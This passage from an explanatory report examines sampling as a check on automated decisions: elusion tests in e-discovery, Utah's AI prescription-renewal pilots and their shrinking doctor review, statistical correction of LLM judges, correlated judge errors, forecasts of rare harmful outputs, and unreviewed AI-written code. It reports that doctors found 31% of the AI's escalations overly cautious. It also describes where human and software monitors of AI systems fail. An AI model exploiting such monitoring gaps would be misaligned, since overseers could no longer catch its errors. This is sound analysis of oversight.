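Recall is 80,000 divided by 93,500, or 86%. A party that tested only the unread pile would have calculated 90%. In the Redgrave study, where people caused nearly all the misses, the difference would have been much larger. By the expert's standard, about 3.7% of the documents that people had read and rejected were relevant, so a sample of 500 rejected documents would have contained about 19 relevant ones.

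Ahmadia and colleagues prefer a single random sample of the whole collection in most cases, because it is simpler and also covers human mistakes. But if richness is low, few of the sampled documents will be relevant. They calculate that estimating recall to within five percentage points can take about 385 relevant documents. At a richness of 2%, a lawyer would have to read more than 19,000 documents to find that many.

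Sampling each type of document separately helps when errors are clustered. Suppose the 900,000 discarded documents in the first example include 5,000 chat messages, and 500 of these are relevant but use slang the software did not learn. The general sample of 1,500 will contain about eight chat messages, and probably no more than one or two relevant ones. A separate sample of 300 chat messages will contain about 30 relevant ones, enough to alert the lawyers to the problem. Ahmadia and colleagues would reserve this extra work for high-stakes cases in which lawyers have reason to think some groups of documents differ from the rest.

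### When one document matters more than thousands

Recall weights all relevant documents equally, whether they are lunch invitations or confessions. If ten documents could decide a case and the software has a 90% chance of finding each one, it has a 65% chance of missing at least one, assuming the misses are independent. The elusion test is unlikely to find a missed document, because in a sample of 1,500 from 900,000, each document has a 1 in 600 chance of selection.

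The figure can also make a review look worse than it is. The 9,000 missed documents may be copies of e-mails that the other side already has, or mention the subject only in passing. The *Broiler Chicken* order therefore requires the parties to consider the "novelty and materiality" of the missed documents in the sample, as well as the recall estimate, when deciding whether a review is complete. If too many of those documents are important and new, the review continues and the party tests it again. This is sensible, but it depends on the sample containing an important document.

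With privileged documents, the danger is handing over too much. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 documents a party plans to hand over are privileged, and its screening catches 95% of the privileged ones. The opponent will receive the other 100, any of which might reveal the party's legal strategy. A sample could estimate how many the screening missed but would leave nearly all of them in the pile. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) treats human review of the software's privilege decisions as part of a lawyer's duty to supervise.

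### Who grades the sample

Small grading errors have a large effect on an elusion test, because almost everything in the discarded pile is irrelevant. In the first example, the sample of 1,500 contained 15 relevant documents. If the grader also marks 1% of the irrelevant ones as relevant, he will report about 30, and estimated recall will fall from 90% to 82%. If he instead overlooks five of the 15, estimated recall will rise to 93%.

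The grader usually works for the side that wants a high recall estimate. Under the *Broiler Chicken* order, he therefore receives the samples from all the piles mixed, with no sign of where each document came from or how it was marked. He can still be too strict about relevance, but he will then also reject documents from the kept pile, so he cannot easily raise the estimate. However, the order allows the grader to be a lawyer from the original review, who may repeat his earlier mistakes.

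An expert can make mistakes even when grading blind. After the Redgrave expert finished, the researchers showed him the language model's reasons for flagging 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant. He changed his mind about ten and, according to Cameron, moved six more to borderline. If the ten changes were correct, he had originally missed at least 12% of the relevant documents.

Keeling presents this as a way for software to help experts. Cameron replies that nobody knows whether the model had corrected the expert or merely persuaded him. The researchers also did not ask the expert to reconsider any document that he had marked relevant and the model had not, so the exercise could only improve the model's score. Cameron proposes repeating the exercise in both directions, with a second expert to judge the changes. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a version that most legal teams could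 afford. The grader works without seeing the earlier decisions, then reviews every disagreement and logs each change.

### Who sees the sample

*Magistrate Judge Peck Addresses TAR, Provides Insight on Important Issues* (2015) reports that in *Rio Tinto*, Peck did not decide how much a party must reveal about the documents it uses to train its software. The parties had agreed on disclosure, but Mondaq notes that Peck said courts were split when parties disagreed. With language models, the disclosure question extends to the written instructions, which may show how a lawyer sees the case.

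Parties also argue about the test results. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, Uber agreed in 2024 to disclose its recall and richness in litigation over sexual assaults on passengers, but resisted giving the underlying numbers. A recall of about 90% could be based on 15 relevant documents in the sample or on one, and an opponent who sees only the percentage cannot work out the range. In a 2025 case about insulin prices, both sides accepted that the software needed testing but disagreed about which documents the test should cover.

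The *Broiler Chicken* order gives the opponent a table of the expert's decision on every sampled document, the recall calculation and a copy of each relevant, non-privileged document that the review had missed. The opponent does not receive the documents that the expert called irrelevant, so it cannot check whether he misjudged any of them. Running a new search term over the discarded pile is a partial solution. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a 2023 case in Illinois, the results of such a search cast doubt on the elusion test.

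## Utah's AI prescribing pilots: from every prescription to a monthly sample

When Utah let AI systems prescribe medicine, it decided in advance how doctors' checks would be reduced, whereas a judge in a lawsuit can wait for the results of a sample before letting lawyers stop reading documents. The state's agreement with the company Doctronic specifies when doctors may stop checking every prescription and what share they must check after that. A second company, Nolla Health, follows a similar timetable. A schedule agreed in advance is harder to bargain down than the sampling rates for mortgages were, but it may still not suit the errors these systems make.

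### What the two systems do

Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the prescription with the records of Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network, and asks her about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If a renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system sends the pharmacy an order for a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it passes the request to a doctor.

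The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 permitted drugs, from vitamins to antidepressants and blood thinners. Although the agreement is titled a draft, all parties signed it in October 2025. The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The pilot began in January 2026, and Medical Economics (2026) reported that patients paid $4 per renewal.

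Nolla's system issues first prescriptions, but only for acne creams and other treatments applied to the skin. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The app then scores the severity of their acne and, if appropriate, writes a prescription. It refers severe or complex cases to a doctor, according to Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026). KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reported in October that the system was already prescribing for some patients.

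### The rules that Utah waived

State and federal laws do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules for a company in return for data and safeguards. The state's licensing division promised not to enforce its ban on unlicensed practice, or certain telehealth rules, against renewals made under Doctronic's agreement.

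The division similarly promised not to discipline the doctors named on the renewals for relying on the AI, provided that they do nothing else in the case and have no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, a renewal can therefore name a doctor who has never read it.

Utah cannot waive federal law, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, the Associated Press reports. Patients keep their right to sue. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the AI's output, a clause that Doctronic's agreement lacks. Michelle Mello of Stanford found Doctronic's agreement unclear about who is accountable if a prescribing error injures someone, according to TechTarget's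 *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

### How the checks shrink

Both schedules have three steps. Doctronic's comes from its signed agreement, and Nolla's from a company post that ABC News quotes.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Full review before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, by two doctors independently |
| Full review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
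| Sample | 5% to 10% of renewals a month | 10% of prescriptions a month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |
| Conditions for moving on | Number of patients; benchmarks without figures | 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events, written state approval |

Some accounts of Doctronic's schedule differ from the contract. Medical Economics and the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reported that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The contract sorts its drugs into nine classes, so this rule would require 2,250 checks before the system could work alone in all of them.

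Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published seven months into the pilot, reported that the company would sample 10% of cases in the second phase. The contract, however, requires doctors to review every renewal in that phase. If each of the 1,000 patients had one renewal, sampling would cut reviews from 1,000 to about 100. Finding no errors in 100 reviews would support an upper bound of only 3% on the error rate, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 reviews.

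The director of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy may change Doctronic's review schedule in writing after consulting the licensing division. The office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, mentions an agreed change to the data that Doctronic reports but none to the review schedule. The page describes the first three months, so a later amendment is possible. Until one appears, the signed agreement is the best evidence of what the state requires.

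Doctronic was still in the first phase seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. By then, most of the agreement's original 12-month term had passed, though the state can extend it once by up to a year. Nolla says its first two stages will last at least four and eight weeks, respectively. If its pilot began when the company announced it on 5 October 2026, monthly sampling cannot start before 28 December.

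### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. The table converts the percentages into numbers for an imaginary 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 91% of recommended renewals | 655 |
| Only the second doctor agreed | 6% of recommended renewals | 43 |
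| Neither doctor agreed | 3% of recommended renewals | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Doctor agreed with this | 69% of escalations | 193 |
| Doctor found it overly cautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

When the first doctor did not agree to a renewal, it was because he wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. That does not mean the renewal would have harmed the patient. In the first two monthly reports, Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and its doctors as at most a "minor-to-moderate risk".

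The 97% agreement rate after a second opinion is less reassuring than it looks, because second doctors reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. Their reviews could raise the rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the renewals that the first doctors approved, and had questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have agreed with the AI in only about 83% of cases. The published figures do not show how often second doctors would question approved renewals.

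Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, as Fierce Healthcare notes, and the company gains if the pilot moves to its next phase. The state has begun an independent review. Outside doctors could show whether the company's reviewers are too lenient, especially if they recheck renewals those reviewers approved.

Reviewers will have more trouble finding what the AI failed to ask. The published agreement rates measure whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention kidney disease and the system did not ask, every reviewer could approve the renewal in good faith. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. It weighed the benefits against the fact that doctors often have little information when they renew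 prescriptions themselves.

The 91% is also well below the 99.2% that Doctronic used in its application. That figure came from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by the company's two founders, and is the share of cases in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's. The tasks differ, so the lower figure does not show that the system got worse, but it suggests that results from one medical task are a poor guide to another.

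### Does the schedule fit the errors?

If doctors find no harmful renewals among Doctronic's first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. This bound applies to the whole mix of drugs. With 192 drugs on the list, 250 patients average little more than one per drug.

The list includes five drugs that prevent blood clots, for which a wrong renewal can cause serious bleeding. If patients were spread evenly over all the drugs, six or seven of the first 250 would be taking one of these five. Even if all their renewals were sound, the true error rate for these drugs could still be more than a third. In practice, common drugs will account for most renewals, and some rare ones may not appear at all.

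Some errors, such as misreading a label or matching the wrong patient, do not depend on the drug. They can occur in any renewal, so all 250 reviews help to find them. The first phase is therefore a reasonable test of the steps common to all renewals, but a very weak test of the medical judgement that each drug requires.

The second phase adds 1,000 patients. If an error harms one patient in 1,000, there is a 22% chance that it occurs among the first 250 patients and a 71% chance among the first 1,250. But in this phase, the doctor reads the case after the order has gone to the pharmacy. The agreement sets no deadline for this reading, so a patient could finish a 30-day supply before anyone notices a mistake, although Nolla's weekly reviews limit that delay.

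In the third phase, the chance of finding the same error depends on how many renewals the system handles.

| Renewals a month | Reviews at 5% | Chance of including the error | Reviews at 10% | Chance of including the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 1% | 20 | 2% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 10% | 200 | 18% |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 63% | 2,000 | 86% |

At 2,000 renewals a month and a 5% sample, reviewers would see the error in about one month in ten. By the time they first saw a case, the error would have harmed about 20 patients on average. If fewer than 250 patients used the service in its first seven months, as the contract's definition of the first phase implies, it averaged fewer than 36 patients a month. With one renewal per patient, a 5% sample would contain at most about two cases a month, too few for useful monitoring.

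The contract fixes a sampling rate instead of a sample size, so the company has to review more cases as volume grows. A bad renewal therefore keeps the same chance of selection. But between 90% and 95% of patients receive a renewal that no doctor checks, unless something else draws attention to it.

Other safeguards might catch errors that the monthly sample misses. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a doctor, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Doctronic also promised that a language model would check every interaction. If patients notice harm, the company is likely to learn of it from a complaint before it does from the sample, but a patient who stays on a slightly wrong dose may never complain.

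The sample works much better for frequent problems. If two doctors would question 3% of 2,000 renewals, a random sample of 100 will include at least one of those 60 renewals 95% of the time, and three on average. Reviewers can follow up on those three, but the other 57 go through without their review.

Doctronic could use the same 100 reviews differently. If 60 of the 2,000 renewals were for drugs that prevent clots, doctors could read all 60 and a random 40 of the rest. They would catch far more of the dangerous errors but know less about the other drugs, since finding no errors in 40 renewals is compatible with an error rate of about 7%. The agreement leaves such choices open. It does not require the monthly sample to be random, or specify who picks it or who decides between 5% and 10%.

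Nolla's schedule has a firmer test because it sets targets for agreement. If the 95% target applies to the first 100 patients, the system passes with up to five disagreements, like a factory plan with n = 100 and c = 5. A system with a true disagreement rate of 10% would have a 6% chance of passing. The result also depends on whether the company counts agreement before or after second opinions. At Doctronic's rates, a system would pass about one time in ten on first opinions (91% agreement) and about nine times in ten after second opinions (97%).

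The other target, no serious adverse events, is weaker. Finding none among 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and finding none among 500 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%. This matters less for acne creams than it would for heart drugs, because acne creams rarely cause serious harm.

### What would bring back full review

Military buyers had to tighten inspection after rejecting two lots out of five. Doctronic's agreement has no similar rule, so no result automatically returns the pilot to full review. The agreement lists benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the AI and how often pharmacists escalate a renewal, but doesn't set figures the system must reach.

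The state can demand more detailed reports and a plan for fixing a problem, and the agreement becomes void if the company cannot produce an adequate plan. The state can also end the agreement at any time for any reason. News From The States reported that officials may modify or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. But without figures for those benchmarks, officials have to decide what counts as a miss after seeing the results, when the company will have customers who rely on the service.

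In this phase, the state could, for example, require doctors to resume checking every renewal if they find two or more harmful ones in a month's sample of 100. If the true rate of harmful renewals were one in 1,000, a sample would trigger this requirement by chance less than once in 200 months. If the rate rose to 3%, a sample would trigger it in about four months out of five.

Updates to the software raise a related problem. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, because doctors had found so many escalations too cautious. Approving all of those would have raised the system's renewal rate from 72% to about 81%. A looser setting might also approve some requests that the system was right to escalate. The company also hopes to add more drugs, possibly including injectables.

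The test on 250 patients covered only the version of the system in use at the time. Under the agreement, the system is expected to be updated regularly, but the count does not restart after an update. International standards for factory sampling are stricter, since a supplier's good record counts only while the production process stays the same. Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after approval without the same scrutiny again.

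### Objections from doctors

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board complained that nobody had consulted it before the launch. It also objected on medical grounds that a refill is an occasion for a doctor to reassess the treatment. Without that reassessment, it wrote, patients may stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years".

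This objection would stand even if doctors reviewed a large sample. A reviewer who asks only whether a renewal is acceptable will approve a drug that still works, even if a newer one might work better. Doctronic answered in its application that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician, in person or remotely. If many ordinary renewals are as cursory as the company says, the AI's questions may be an improvement, but the published results do not compare the two.

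The American College of Physicians, which has 1,827 internal medicine physicians in Utah, sent a milder letter to the board's chair. The College welcomed the state's willingness to experiment and accepted that AI may help with routine administrative work, but called for "appropriate caution and oversight" wherever AI is used in clinical settings.

The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered the board the next day. It pointed out that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, described each agreement as a "controlled test" and said the state had no interest in any company's profits. It refused to suspend the pilot, because a doctor was still reviewing every refill. The AI office later set up a joint working group with the board.

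The reply was sound for the first phase, when a doctor could stop a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy, but it does not justify the later phases. The state has been patient so far, and wrote in its published results that officials "aren't rushing" to make the system less cautious. On its status page, it reported no serious safety incidents in the first three months, but also that outside testers had found the system vulnerable to people who deliberately try to trick it. Officials would learn little about those vulnerabilities by reviewing ordinary patients' renewals.

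Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants a licensing system for AI, with common standards for deciding when a product is ready to practise. Currently, each company proposes its own schedule and the state negotiates the terms, which may explain why Nolla has numerical targets and Doctronic does not. Nolla's agreement also provides for state-vetted auditors, who would receive data without patients' names.

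### Whether a sample counts as review

Utah has continued to expand the programme, approving three pilots in October 2026 that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). It has also signed contracts to test tools with large hospital groups, including University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

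On 24 November the AI office published a draft law for the legislature's 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's three classes of medical AI. An assistive system takes clinical action only after a clinician decides on it. A directive system acts under an approved protocol, and a clinician reviews the action afterwards. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review".

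The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed clinician's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, so checking one patient's renewal would not count as reviewing another's. Even the sampled renewals would not qualify, because the doctor reads them after the order has gone out. Doctronic's second phase would not qualify either, although a doctor eventually reads every case. The draft would also hold the company responsible as a healthcare provider and would not protect it from malpractice claims. Officials describe the text as "not set in stone".

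European data protection law also focuses on the individual decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article does not mention sampling, but the right belongs to each person, so the natural reading is that an unsampled renewal is solely automated even if a doctor checks other patients' renewals. A later check would not change how the system made the original decision. The regulation permits some automated decisions based on health data, for instance with the patient's explicit consent, but the patient must be able to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Doctronic already asks its Utah patients for consent and lets them request a doctor. Under European rules, it would have to offer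 these protections to every patient, however many renewals its doctors sampled.

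## AI output at scale: software judges everything and people check a sample

Many organisations now check AI output and online content much as Doctronic plans to check its renewals. An AI judge (a language model that labels content or grades another system's output) reviews everything or a very large sample, and people check some of its verdicts. Organisations need this human-checked sample to measure how often the judge is wrong, as well as to help estimate how many items are bad.

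### How Pinterest measures what its users see

Pinterest, an image-sharing website, wants to know what share of views go to content that breaks its rules, a measure called prevalence. User reports don't measure this because many people who see harmful content never report it, including some who were looking for it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year.

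Violations are rare, so a simple random sample would consist almost entirely of harmless posts. Pinterest instead gives each post a weight. In one of the simpler settings, this is

weight = views × risk score

The risk score comes from software that Pinterest already uses to enforce its rules. On each draw, a post's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of all posts. A post with 10,000 views and a risk score of 0.2 is therefore about 22 times as likely to be drawn as one with 100 views and a score of 0.9.

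A sample chosen this way contains far too many risky posts. To undo the bias, Pinterest divides each post's views by its chance of selection before adding them up:

prevalence = (sum of views ÷ chance for violating posts) / (sum of views ÷ chance for all sampled posts)

With the weight above, the views cancel out and each sampled post counts in inverse proportion to its risk score. A post scored 0.01 counts 90 times as much as one scored 0.9. Poor risk scores make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, as long as every post has some chance of selection. Pinterest adds a small constant to the scores, so even a post that looks harmless can enter the sample.

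A language model then labels the sampled posts. It receives the image or frames from the video, the title and a description of the policy, and returns a label and a short reason. It labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day, depending on the policy, at about 5% of the cost of human review. Before a measurement starts, the model has to meet a minimum standard on a gold set of posts labelled by policy specialists. After that, people label a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest retests the model on new gold sets. Dobi and colleagues report that the model's accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers'. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders cannot check those estimates.

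Pinterest's samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations when it used the risk scores as when it weighted by views alone. The gain in precision can be much smaller. Suppose a site has a million posts with equal views. Its software flags 10,000 of them as risky, and 3,000 of these break the rules. Of the other 990,000, only 990 do. The site can label 2,000 posts.

| | 2,000 at random | 1,000 from each group |
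|---|---|---|
| Violations found, on average | 8 | 301 |
| Share of the sample | 0.4% | 15% |
| Estimated prevalence after correction | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Margin of error, in percentage points | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The second sample contains 38 times as many violations, but its margin is less than a third narrower. On average, it includes only one violation from the ordinary group, and that post represents 990. Dobi and colleagues warn that a few heavily weighted posts can distort a day's estimate in the same way.

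### Correcting the judge with human labels

Reweighting corrects for the choice of posts but not for wrong labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. At those rates, a system that is right 50% of the time would score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%. The weaker system's score is too high and the stronger system's is too low, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 24.

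Most researchers respond by trying to build a better judge. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) takes the other approach, which is to accept that judges are biased, measure the bias on a small set of human labels and remove it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula for this method, called prediction-powered inference. If a label is 1 for a bad item and 0 for a good one, then

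corrected rate = judge's rate − average of (judge's label − human label)

Suppose a software judge flags 3% of 100,000 outputs as bad. People check a random 1,000 and find 40 bad ones. The judge had flagged 30 of those and no good ones. Its rate in the sample is therefore one percentage point too low, so the corrected estimate for all the outputs is 3% + 1%, or 4%.

The human sample alone would also have given 4%, but with a wider margin of error. Chen and colleagues' variance formula shows how much the judge narrows that margin.

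| Outputs graded by the judge | Outputs checked by people | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.6 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 4,000 | 0.3 |

Using the software judge halves the margin of error. Without it, people would have to check about 3,800 outputs to reach the same margin. But having the judge grade a hundred times as many outputs barely narrows the margin further, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the judge's errors, and only more human checks reduce that.

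A judge can also make the estimate worse. If it disagreed with people on 5% of outputs, a large error rate when only 4% of outputs are bad, the margin would be 1.4 points, wider than if the organisation had ignored the judge. A refinement gives a poor judge's verdicts less weight, moving towards zero if they add nothing. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that the result should then be no worse than human labels alone, but this guarantee holds only for large samples. The paper's software requires at least 15 human labels before it reports anything, which is far too few when errors are rare. A sample of 15 outputs from this collection would include no bad ones more than half the time.

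Lee and colleagues prefer an older correction that estimates misses and false alarms separately:

true rate = (judge's rate − false alarm rate) / (share of bad items caught − false alarm rate)

In the example, the judge catches 75% of bad outputs and raises no false alarms, so the true rate is 3% divided by 0.75, again 4%. The two methods differ when quality changes. If 8% of next month's outputs are bad, the judge will flag 6%. Adding last month's one-point correction gives 7%, while dividing by 0.75 gives the correct 8%. Dividing works only if the judge still catches 75% of bad outputs, and it may catch far fewer of a new kind. When nothing has changed, dividing, the older method, has a margin of about 0.7 points instead of 0.6.

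Pinterest treats this correction as optional and usually reports the uncorrected figure, monitoring the judge's error rates separately. That is reasonable for spotting trends, because if the judge always catches three-quarters of violations, a doubling in violations will still show up in the figure. But the reported level could be far from the true level.

### Why checking only the flagged items hides the misses

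Many organisations send people only the outputs the judge flags, because somebody has to decide what to do about them. In the example, reviewers who checked all 3,000 flagged outputs would find them all bad. They might conclude that the judge was perfect, although it had missed 1,000 bad outputs among the 97,000 that nobody checked.

The outputs that the judge didn't flag are a much larger group and need their own random sample, like the elusion test that lawyers run on discarded documents. About 1% of these unflagged outputs are bad, so a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one bad output. Checking only the outputs where the judge had the lowest confidence would miss the mistakes it made with high confidence.

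### Getting the same confidence from fewer checks

Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to use fewer. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues studied language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. They divided a model's judgments into groups, called strata, and sampled from each in proportion to its size. After each human check, they recalculated how well the model agreed with people, and they stopped once the margin of error fell below 0.05.

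Stratifying helps when the model's error rate differs between groups but is fairly uniform within each one. A simple random sample may by chance contain too many judgments from an error-prone group, so the reviewer has to check more judgments to average this out. Drawing the right proportion from each group prevents this imbalance.

Merlo and colleagues tested several ways of forming the groups, using three models on three collections of searches that people had already graded. Grouping by the label the model had assigned worked best. The label predicted whether the model was right more accurately than the model's probability for that label, which many organisations use to decide what to check. In the best case, stratifying reduced the number of human checks by 85%. The stopping rule also needs a minimum sample, because if the first few checks in every group agree with the model, the calculated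 margin of error is zero and the procedure stops almost at once.

An organisation that only has to accept or reject a batch of labels can use acceptance sampling, which Klie and colleagues found could halve the number of checks. Suppose a team wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a batch in which 5% of the labels are wrong. It can check 124 labels and accept the batch if no more than two are wrong. A batch with 1% errors would pass 87% of the time. Estimating an error rate of around 5% to within two points would take about 460 checks. Acceptance sampling doesn't give the team that precise an estimate, but the team doesn't need one if it is only deciding whether to pay for the batch or send it back.

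### Mistakes that repeat and samples that expire

A clerk who misunderstands an instruction mostly affects only the files she handles. But one version of an AI model may process every file, and it can repeat a mistake whenever the same circumstances arise. If it misreads the dates on one supplier's invoices, and that supplier sends 1% of 100,000 invoices, about 1,000 will be wrong.

A random sample of 300 invoices has the usual 95% chance of including at least one of these misread invoices. A reviewer who checks only another supplier's invoices will miss them all, as Evans Medical's testers did when they took bottles only from the top shelf. Once someone finds one misread date, the company can search for the supplier's other invoices and correct them all.

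Earlier samples become much less useful when the model changes. If reviewers found no errors in 3,000 outputs from the old version, its error rate was probably below 0.1%. But that sample puts no upper bound on the new version's error rate, even if the developer calls the update minor. Software companies change their models often, sometimes without telling customers.

The judge can change too. If the share of outputs it flags rises from 3% to 4% in the month the company updates it, the outputs could have got worse or the judge could have got stricter. Running the old and new judges on the same outputs would separate the two effects. Pinterest does something similar when it updates its risk scores, checking that the old and new versions give the same prevalence within the margin of error. It also keeps the same version of the judge where it can, and periodically relabels old content to keep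 its figures comparable.

### Judges that share blind spots

Some organisations use several AI judges and trust a verdict when most of them agree. This works best if the judges make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this on pairs of answers for which the better one was already known. They measured the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide, and calculated how many independent judges the group was worth:

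n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five small models, each given two different sets of instructions, served as ten judges. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three of the strongest models, each from a different company, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When one was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors had been independent. By the formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

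Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, using the small models' results to measure it, and the correlation among the strong models hardly changed. This suggests that the correlation is not mainly due to some questions being hard for every model. Adding the small models to a group of six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority verdict of this mixed group was still slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models alone, so greater independence does not justify every loss of accuracy.

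*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found the same problem in judges of different designs. It compared language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and no explanation. When the decision model Jev was confidently wrong, the language models repeated its answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. The figure for the other decision model was 86.5%. Sending uncertain cases from a decision model to a language model therefore raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, though it did save money.

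In that experiment, an AI judge's answer was "wrong" if it differed from the human label, and some human labels are debatable. On most of the tests that used rating scales, the AI judges gave lower marks than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed unwritten conventions. Some of the errors the AI judges shared may therefore reflect that they were all stricter than people. An organisation that wants to match human judgment still cannot detect this strictness by adding another AI judge.

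The danger is greatest when the judge resembles the system it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer, and that they overrate models from their own family most. A company that grades one model's answers with a closely related model may therefore get a high score for mistakes that both models make.

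### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Neither people nor software judges can grade a failure that has not yet happened, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from each query's probability of producing a harmful answer. They either calculate this probability from the model's internal figures or estimate it by asking the same question many times. They then take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and fit a straight line, on a suitable scale, to how the probability rises as queries get rarer.

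On this scale, the forecast multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor for each tenfold increase in queries. For example, if the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance, the factor is two-thirds.

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|
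| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

A developer who only counted harmful answers would probably have seen none in the first 1,000 queries and might have thought the model safe.

The forecast depends on only ten queries, so a slightly different test set can change it considerably. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous direction, though a simpler method was too low 72% of the time. They tested increases of up to a thousandfold, which is much smaller than the increase from a small test to billions of queries. They also assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries, which won't be true when attackers learn what works and change their queries.

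### Code that nobody reads

Programmers traditionally read each other's code before merging it (adding it to a shared program). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites the companies' own reports that AI now writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

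A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged changes within a year. The average active developer proposed 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The company's total volume of changes grew, while human review fell.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 1,000 | 3,100 |
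| Reviewed by a person | 890 | 2,110 |
| With a written human comment | 390 | 650 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 110 | 990 |

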